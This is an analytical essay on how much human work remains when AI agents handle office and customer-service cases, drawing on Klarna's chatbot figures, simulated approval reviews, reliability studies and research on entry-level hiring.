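Customers also ask for the same thing in different words. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on general tasks and on simulated customer service for an airline. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions and made some software tools fail. Most agents still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the wording changed. For reasons like these, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms test agents repeatedly and set the minimum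 acceptable results beforehand.

### Simulated company reviews

Office work often goes through several stages, and a mistake at any one of them can spoil the result. Canale tested this with 300 fictional projects in which a company wants to buy, connect or build software. Each project goes through five or six reviews, such as legal, security and procurement. In each review, the model reads the evidence and decides whether the project may go ahead. It also has to list the problems and the necessary actions, quote its evidence and stay within its authority. The model passes a review only if it gets every part right.

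| Low-cost model | Single reviews passed | Complete sequences passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.98% | 76.92% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.29% | 42.33% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74.18% | 24.67% |

Gemini's drop is about as large as it would be if the six reviews passed or failed independently. If each review has a 94.98% chance of passing, all six pass 73% of the time. Canale also ran 15 of the projects three more times with each model. Gemini completed 35 of its 45 runs, but only nine of the 15 projects passed all three times.

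However, Gemini made the right decision in all 1,694 reviews, and its 85 failures were all errors in quoting the evidence. In one, it correctly rejected a project that lacked a required component, but quoted two facts in the opposite order from the source. When Canale used a looser check that ignored differences in order and number format, 94.98% of complete sequences passed, which happens to match the strict rate for single reviews. The share of projects that need a person therefore depends on the company's standards as well as on the model. It is 23% if the company sends every misquotation to a clerk, and about 5% if it accepts harmless ones.

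Simulated reviews are weak evidence about real offices, mainly because one set of rules produced both the cases and the correct answers. The models received the relevant facts in a tidy, structured form, and nobody disputed the policy. An ordinary program without AI passed all 1,700 reviews by applying the rules. In a real office, much of the work is finding the facts in contracts and emails, or asking a colleague who remembers them. Policies also contradict each other. Real reviews could therefore go much worse, although stronger models than these three would presumably do better. The test also didn't measure human working time.

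One of Canale's examples carries over to real offices. Two versions of a project had identical text in all 26 of their Word documents, but the correct decisions differed because the supplier's background check had a different status in each, which only a separate data file recorded. No reviewer, human or machine, could have got both cases right from the Word documents alone. Access to the data file removes this kind of exception, which a better model can't do without it.

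### Klarna's customer service

The best-known live deployment is at Klarna, a Swedish payments company that introduced an AI assistant for customer service in February 2024. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and cut the average time to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to two, according to The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025).

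In 2025 Klarna partly changed course. It began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human, and planned to replace its few thousand outsourced agents. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* calls this a sharp reversal. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had given cost too much weight in its decisions. Finextra's *Klarna takes foot off AI gas* describes the change as an acknowledgement that people often still want to talk to a human.

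Siemiatkowski rejected the claim that the project had failed. He said Klarna was giving AI more customer service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, and later figures support him. The consultancy WhiteSight's *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026) reports that the assistant handles 80% of chats, with no loss of customer satisfaction. So the share of chats going to people fell from about a third in early 2024 to about a fifth in 2026. But a chat may count as handled even if the customer gave up.

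Klarna's official figures are less specific. In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna reported that headcount had fallen 49% since late 2022 while revenue had doubled. Those numbers cover the whole company, so they don't show how many chats ended without involving a person.

The evidence from insurance claims has the same limit. CTech's *Lemonade rallies on strong results, shows AI is paying off* reports that the insurer Lemonade cut its claims costs, and that its workforce shrank by 6% over 13 quarters while it added 1.2 million customers. These results suggest that each customer needs less human work, but they don't show how many claims the software settled alone.

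The premise that some cases always remain also holds for agents. After two years of better models, Klarna's staff still handle a substantial share of chats. Some of these chats reach them because the customer prefers a person, a source of exceptions that warehouses don't have. The premise fails only where the facts are complete and the rules explicit, as in Canale's reviews, and companies could often automate such work without AI.

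### How long the leftover cases take

Klarna's figures give a rough idea of the handling-time ratio, k. If two-thirds of the chats equalled the work of 700 people, the other third would need 350 at the same speed. Yet in 2025 the company still used a few thousand outside agents. If 2,000 of them worked only on the remaining chats, each of those chats took an agent, on average, nearly six times as long as a chat the assistant handled would have.

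The true ratio is probably well below six. The outside agents may also have answered phone calls and emails, and some may have worked part-time. But a ratio above one is plausible, because Siemiatkowski described a division of labor in which AI answers the easy questions and people provide a premium service.

The claim about 700 staff may itself exaggerate the saving. By early 2026, according to Sacra, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff. The assistant's share of chats had risen from about 67% to 80%, and raising 700 in the same proportion gives 840. If the total number of chats hasn't changed much, Klarna may be crediting the assistant with the same amount of time for every chat. If the assistant gets the easy ones, people would have needed less time than that to answer them.

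Other cases are hard for an agent but easy for a person. Kelly and colleagues found that models generally did well on the kinds of question people most often got wrong. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models struggled to count objects and read text in pictures. If an agent hands over a claim because it can't read a blurred receipt, a person may resolve the claim in seconds.

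Agents have an advantage over robots when a person takes over, because software can keep a complete record of the case and pass on a summary. Canale warns that if an agent passed on only an error message, the specialist would have to start again.

The premise that exceptions take longer applies partly to AI agents. It probably holds for disputes and unusual requests, which are hard for anyone, but not for small failures of perception.

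### Whether people have to stand by

An AI agent that stalls holds up only the case it is working on, while a stalled robot can block an aisle. Copying software costs almost nothing, so other copies of the agent can carry on with the rest of the work and the company needs no spare machines. The stalled case can wait in a queue until morning unless it is due before then.

People can always help an AI agent remotely because they never have to handle a physical object. Every office can therefore share helpers, whereas only some warehouses can. In the earlier example, two remote helpers replaced fifty attendants who had each waited at a small site. Klarna has tested going further by recruiting some of its customers as helpers, who log in when demand is high. This would remove much of the idle time that makes it expensive to keep helpers on standby.

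Retries are cheap too. Canale paid about $72 in model fees for Gemini's reviews, or roughly four cents each. Four cents pays for about seven seconds of a person's time at $22 an hour. A company could run every review five times and accept the most common answer for less than it would pay for a minute of human work.

Voting helps only when a model's errors are inconsistent. Questions that the model got wrong every time made up half of the shortfall that Kelly and colleagues measured. When attempts disagree, the company also needs a way to recognise the right one. The computer-use agent could complete 78% of its tasks within ten attempts, but a user wouldn't get the full benefit without a reliable check. Some actions also aren't safe to repeat. An agent that retries a refund after a network error may pay the customer twice, unless the payment system blocks duplicates.

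Live service still needs people on duty, because a customer in a chat won't wait until morning, but they can work from one office that serves a whole company or several. The premise that people must stay within reach therefore applies only partly to live service, and not at all to work that can wait. This is the biggest difference between agents and robots, and it makes small deployments of agents much easier to justify.

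### Mistakes that look like finished work

Agents pose a different problem because they often fail without stopping. Amazon's stowing robot detected the problem and kept hold of the item in about two-thirds of its failures. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, 95% of failures were wrong answers and only 5% were visible as failures, mostly because a safety filter had blocked the reply or the reply had run too long.

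The wrong answers were also hard to recognise. In about 40% of failed cases, the answer was nearly right, such as a count that was off by one. Models rarely declined to give a definite answer. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how often models express doubt when they answer correctly, so these figures don't show whether doubt is a useful warning. The models weren't told to pass difficult questions to a person, and agents in an office might do so more often.

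If nobody can tell which cases an agent got wrong, people may have to check the ones that look finished. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a day that used to take people ten minutes each, or 10,000 minutes in total. An agent completes 900 and hands over the other 100, which take people 20 minutes each, or 2,000 minutes. If people also spend three minutes checking each of the 900 completed cases, that adds 2,700 minutes, which is more than the exceptions take, and 47% of the original work remains.

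The office could check only one finished case in ten, which takes 270 minutes and brings the remaining work down to 23%. But if 2% of the finished cases are wrong, there are 18 errors a day, and a random check of one in ten finds about two of them, while the other 16 go out to customers. An undetected mistake adds nothing to the hours worked, so an office can appear to have saved more labour because it checks less.

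A better way to reduce checking is to check only the cases where the agent is least confident. If 12 of the 18 errors fell in the least certain tenth, checking that tenth would catch 12 errors instead of two in the same 270 minutes. Rabanser and colleagues tested how well agents can identify their own errors by asking them to rate their confidence after each task. In simulated customer service, newer models were generally better at separating their successes from their failures. On general tasks they hadn't noticeably improved, and some of the newest were worse. Confidence scores may therefore be useful for sorting airline requests but much less useful for open-ended research.

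A second AI model can also do some of the checking, though it may make the same mistakes. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on a set of four related questions, and 15 failed the same version, while the other three caused few problems. A checker from another company would probably have missed many of those errors too.

Ordinary software is more dependable at catching mistakes that a rule can define. In Canale's test, Gemini made 864 requests to approve a project subject to conditions, and the system automatically refused 466 of them because they broke its rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations that Rabanser and colleagues found in customer service. A payment system can prevent some of these by refusing any refund that exceeds the original price, but it can't determine whether the customer deserved a refund at all.

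Robots also make mistakes that go unnoticed, such as lifting two products at once, so AI agents differ from them only in degree. How easily mistakes are noticed also varies between office tasks, since a crash shows that a program is faulty, but a wrong legal opinion may look convincing for years. Bainbridge's point about watching machines that rarely fail also applies more to checking an agent's work than to most warehouse work, because a reviewer who has approved 200 correct cases in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully.

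An AI agent's effect on labour depends on who bears the risk of its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the result before using it. An agent that is right 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but companies can't safely leave it to act alone. When it works as an assistant, a person stays involved in every case, however rare the exceptions are.

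### How fast agents' failures become rarer

Amazon has to install a better robot arm one building at a time, while an AI company's customers can switch to a better model within days of its release. The models have also improved quickly. The table compares three pairs of models in the tests by Kelly and colleagues, all released within about four months of each other in 2026.

| Earlier and later model | Failures on a single try | Questions not answered correctly 16 times in a row |
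|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 3.2%, then 2.2% | 16.6%, then 7.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.9%, then 2.7% | 20.9%, then 13.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 | 14.3%, then 6.6% | 50.3%, then 26.3% |

Failures on a single try fell by about 30% in the two OpenAI pairs and by more than half in the Anthropic pair. By comparison, better software reduced the failures of Amazon's Robin arms by about a fifth in each of two studies published two years apart. The AI test is small and its questions are short, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference in pace is large.

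Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' reliability improved only slightly over two years of new models, although accuracy rose a lot. This doesn't show that failures are declining slowly, because they designed their reliability score to be independent of accuracy. One part of the score measures how consistent an agent's results are on a task. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, this part of the score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds 10% of the time gets 0.64, the same as one that succeeds 90% of the time, even though the second agent fails a ninth as often. The finding does show that agents remain unpredictable, which makes checking harder.

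Klarna's record is more relevant to jobs, and the decline there has been slower. The share of chats handled by people fell from about a third to a fifth in a little over two years, or by roughly 20% a year, which is close to the rate at which the US Postal Service closed its encoding centres. The assistant took over the first two-thirds of chats within a month of its launch, so progress on the rest has clearly been slower. But measuring from the launch is misleading, because the technology behind the assistant had taken years to develop.

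Klarna's exceptions probably decline more slowly than its models' errors because many of the exceptions aren't errors. A better model doesn't change the mind of a customer who wants to talk to a person. It also can't use a database that the company hasn't connected, or approve a payment that company policy reserves for staff. Managers have to connect the databases and change the policies one at a time, much as Amazon has to convert its buildings one by one.

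The premise that the number of leftover cases falls slowly applies partly to AI agents. Exceptions caused by the model's mistakes can become much rarer within months, for every user at once. Those caused by missing information, limited authority or customers' wishes become rarer only as fast as each company reorganises its work. A company could speed this up by letting its agent approve larger refunds, but it would then have more costly mistakes to look for among the finished cases.

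## What this predicts for mostly routine jobs

Many customer-service agents, dispatchers and clerks have mostly routine jobs, in which most cases follow known rules and a minority need judgement or improvisation. Combined with assumptions about those exceptions, the formula for remaining human work, H = qk + r, gives dated predictions that can be checked against events.

### Eighteen months or nine years

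Suppose an AI agent completes 80% of an office's cases. People handle the other 20%, which take twice as long as the average case used to, and spend another 10% of the old working time on upkeep. Half of the original human work remains (0.2 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.5).

If the share of exceptions then halves three times, to 2.5%, only 15% of the work remains. But the cases left may be the hardest, and if they take six times as long as the old average, 25% of the work remains. The table shows, for two different speeds, when each stage would arrive. In its third column, the time per exception rises by the same proportion with each halving.

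| Exception share | Work left if k stays at 2 | Work left if k rises to 6 | Halving every six months | Halving every three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 50% | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| 10% | 30% | 39% | June 2027 | December 2029 |
| 5% | 20% | 31% | December 2027 | December 2032 |
| 2.5% | 15% | 25% | June 2028 | December 2035 |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and aren't estimates for any real job, but both speeds roughly match some of the evidence. The newest AI models' failures on short test questions were halving every four to eight months in 2026. The share of Klarna's chats that went to people fell at roughly the slower speed, as did the number of the US Postal Service's address-reading centres. Robotic picking is improving more slowly than either speed. At the pace of Amazon's Robin arms, three halvings would take almost 19 years.

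As exceptions become rarer, upkeep eventually takes more time than they do. If k stays at 2, exceptions and upkeep take equal time once 5% of cases are exceptions, and at 2.5% upkeep accounts for two-thirds of the remaining work. Halving exceptions again would then save 2.5% of the original work, while halving upkeep would save 5%. If k has risen to 6, upkeep overtakes exceptions one halving later, by the time they fall to 1.25% of cases. In an office, upkeep is largely checking finished cases, so the last remaining jobs depend heavily on how much of the AI's work a company still wants a person to check.

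### What should change first

If the work disappears slowly enough, employers will probably cut hiring before they lay anyone off. Suppose 20 of an office's 100 staff leave each year and the number of cases stays the same. If exceptions halve every three years and k stays at 2, the office needs about 16% fewer people each year for the first three years. It can hire three or four people in the first year instead of 20, which cuts hiring by about 80% without layoffs. If exceptions halve every six months, the office needs 60% fewer people after a year, so even if it hires nobody, it has 40 people too many.

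Layoffs are less likely when the number of cases is growing. If cases grow by 10% a year, the slow path reduces the need for staff by only about 7% a year.

A fall in hiring mainly hurts people who are looking for their first job. Managers also tend to give beginners the easy cases, which are the ones a machine takes over first.

Employers should also combine their teams for difficult cases. If ten branch offices have four clerks each and a quarter of the work remains, each office has enough work for one clerk and nobody to cover that clerk's holidays. One central team of ten would work better, and a smaller one would probably be enough. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) describes how a job can disappear even though AI has automated only some of its tasks, because what remains is "too small, intermittent, or reorganised to sustain the original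 dedicated role". It lists escalation specialists, who take the cases AI can't resolve, among the new occupations.

Mostly routine jobs should change earlier where mistakes are cheap. A three-minute check by a worker paid $22 an hour costs $1.10. If 2% of finished cases are wrong, a company spends $55 on 50 checks, on average, to find one error. Even if the checks catch every error, checking every case is worthwhile only if the average error costs more than $55. A shop that occasionally refunds a $20 order by mistake can skip most checks, while a company that pays $10,000 supplier invoices needs to keep most of them.

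High volume should also make change come sooner, because it spreads fixed costs over more cases, as in Li and colleagues' model. If low-volume work with expensive mistakes changed first, something other than exceptions and upkeep would have to be setting the pace.

### Three example jobs

Better AI alone can't remove exceptions that come from customers' wishes, missing data or limited authority, and the share of such exceptions differs from job to job. The next table uses invented figures for three jobs in which half of the human work remains today. The last column shows the result if the exceptions that better AI can remove halve three times while k and r stay the same.

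| Job | q | k | r | Exceptions that better AI can remove | Work left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent | 20% | 2 | 10% | Three-quarters | 24% |
| Freight dispatcher | 15% | 3 | 5% | One-third | 37% |
| Accounts clerk | 10% | 2 | 30% | Four-fifths | 36% |

Customer-service jobs should shrink first, because companies receive many similar questions and most wrong answers are easy to correct. Ravindran and colleagues report that voice AI increasingly handles password resets, order queries and appointment confirmations in Indian call centres. They put the cost of a human agent at 8 to 20 rupees a minute and that of a managed voice AI service at 4 to 9. These ranges suggest that human agents cost about twice as much, although the paper also gives a figure of four to five times. People still take calls that raise several problems at once or in which the caller switches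 between languages.

AI may not stay cheaper than human agents. Ravindran and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that resolving one problem with AI will cost over $3 by 2030, more than many offshore agents cost. Some companies might then give cases back to people even though AI could handle them.

A freight dispatcher assigns loads to trucks, tells drivers where to go and changes the plan when something goes wrong. An AI agent can match loads with trucks and send routine updates. But if a truck breaks down at night with a load due at six in the morning, someone has to pay for a tow, find another driver and persuade the customer to accept a late delivery. The agent may produce a workable plan but lack permission to spend the money, or the customer may refuse to negotiate with software.

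Such problems can't wait until morning, so haulage companies need dispatchers on duty at night, when there is little to do. Companies can save the most by having one night desk serve several depots, and they will probably do that before they cut many day jobs. After that, the dispatcher's job should shrink mainly as companies raise the agent's spending limit and connect its software to their customers' systems.

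The accounts clerk handles fewer exceptions but does much more checking. Ravindran and colleagues describe AI tools that read invoices, match them with bank payments and prepare tax returns, while a person approves the result. Vendors report large time savings, but nobody has published independent figures. If the tools read invoices more accurately, the clerk would have fewer exceptions to handle, but would still do most of the checks unless the company also changed its rules.

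A company could start by letting the software pay all invoices under $500 without approval, and raise the limit if it makes few errors. If that halved upkeep to 15%, the work left in the table would fall from 36% to 21%. Clerks' jobs may therefore hold steady for years and then shrink within months of a new approval policy. The law could keep some work with people for longer. In India, for instance, a person has to sign off a statutory audit.

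### What has happened to entry-level hiring

Economists haven't measured exceptions in these occupations, but several studies test whether hiring falls before layoffs rise. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how easily language models could automate each occupation's tasks.

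Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall.

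The gap came from hiring. Young people in exposed occupations didn't leave or lose their jobs more often than before. The declines were largest where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and absent where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This is close to what the slow path predicts.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) finds that firms that adopted AI programming tools hired fewer early-career workers from outside and shifted their demand towards experienced staff, but did not see more departures. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that permanent hires of young people in France fell more in occupations exposed to AI. Terminations also fell, and firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as others. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI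 Exposure* (2026), Atkinson and Yamco also found a link to AI exposure only for younger workers, and they think AI has raised overall unemployment only slightly.

AI may not have caused all of this. In one comparison by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to nine points after they adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. Education could be a rival explanation, or it could be part of how AI affects employment, since AI may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that people learn at university. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT was released.

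Remote work is another possible explanation. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) describes hiring research in which AI's apparent effect shrinks sharply, often to nothing, once the analysis accounts for remote work. In the payroll data, accounting for remote work reduces the 18-point difference only to 15.

Two studies found little or no effect of AI on employment. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) used records of all private-sector jobs in Norway and found almost no difference between the most and least exposed occupations by February 2026. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that the unemployment rate of American graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 hadn't risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the study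 also counted people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

The American results don't necessarily conflict, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a less exposed occupation, which reduces employment in the exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. The Norwegian result is harder to reconcile with a strong effect of AI, since Norwegian companies can buy the same models.

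Employers expect AI to reduce their hiring only slightly. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), more than 1,200 firms rated AI's likely effect on their hiring from 1 (a substantial decrease) to 5 (a substantial increase), with 3 meaning no effect. The average was 2.7 for entry-level staff and 2.8 for experienced staff.

New companies might eventually replace some of the missing jobs. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, so it counts jobs at newly opened American workplaces separately from changes at existing ones. In one comparison, it estimates that new workplaces added jobs equal to 5.7% of 2019 employment, but the standard error is just as large, so the true figure could easily be zero.

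Hiring fewer entry-level workers could also make exceptions more expensive to handle later. *Execution and Evaluation* predicts that if people learn to judge difficult cases by first doing easy ones, the supply of experienced evaluators will decline only when the people not hired today would have become senior. An accounts department could go ten years without hiring junior clerks before it noticed a shortage of people who could spot a suspicious invoice. By then, each exception might take longer to handle, and the company might need more checks.

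### Much more code, slightly more software

Programming is a useful test of what happens when machines speed up most of a job but people still review the results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when the tools were less common.

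Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the same developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to stages that still need people. An agent can write a whole set of changes, but someone has to review it before it goes into the product. Much of this reviewing is upkeep in H = qk + r, because people review good changes as well as bad ones. A model that made half as many mistakes wouldn't halve the reviewing unless reviewers began to trust it more.

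They estimate that machine output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simple example gives an idea of what that means. Let X be the code that goes into one stage, L the human effort there and Y the output. If the two inputs matter equally and both start at 1, then

1/Y³ = ½ (1/X³ + 1/L³)

If AI raises the supply of code, X, by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by no more than 26%, because reviewers would have no extra time. The full model has several stages, so this simpler version only illustrates why the gains fade.

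If developers work the same hours, 30% more releases means about 23% less working time per release. This saving is substantial, but much smaller than the figures for code suggest. A manager who cut programming staff in proportion to the growth in commits would soon have too few people to review the code.

App stores received more new apps after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether users need time to find them. The 30% figure may understate the gain, because their data omit software that companies write for internal use and because a release can contain more or better features than it used to.

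### How fast could it go?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier described AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They think slow organisations can change. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they want to know how trials could become faster.

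They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. Exceptions in office work often resemble open-ended tasks because nobody has written down what a correct answer would be.

One argument for a faster pace is that most people have badly underestimated AI progress so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd had expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters also expected AI to take until the end of 2026 to reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person three hours, but it did so in April.

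Todd blames part of the error on measuring progress in percentage points. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, just like one that rises from 10% to 20%, but people tend to dismiss the smaller change. People can easily make the same mistake with exceptions.

Forecasters also underestimated the use of AI. Most expected people to use it for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. This counts against the idea that organisations are always slower than expected, though using AI for a task is much easier than reorganising a department around it. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

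So both sides can be right about what they have measured so far. They disagree about whether companies will adjust faster once the models are good enough. The slow path fits the record of live deployments better, but that record is short and mostly comes from models much weaker than today's.

By June 2028 the two paths should be easy to tell apart. A company that sends 20% of its cases to people in December 2026 would by then send about 14% on the slow path and 2.5% on the fast one. The timing of the declines would also help explain them. If exceptions fell at many companies within weeks of a new model's release, capability would be setting the pace. If companies with the same model diverged for years, and each improved only after changing its rules or connecting its databases, Kapoor and colleagues would be right about the bottleneck.

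Jobs could also disappear quickly if new companies designed around AI need far fewer people and take customers from older rivals, even if the older firms never reorganise. In software, if releases began to rise as fast as commits, that would also support the view that change will be fast, because it would mean that reviewing no longer limits output.

In the payroll data, the gap for young workers grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026. If it keeps widening at that rate, it will reach about 28% by June 2028. On the fast path, the gap should widen much more and spread to older workers, and layoffs should rise. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to predict whether the trend will continue, but they plan to update the study's key results every month.

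Companies' own figures need more careful reading, because a business can reduce its exception share by making it harder for customers to reach a person, and reduce upkeep by checking less. A fall to 2.5% would be good evidence for the fast path only if complaints, repeat contacts and corrections hadn't risen over the same period.
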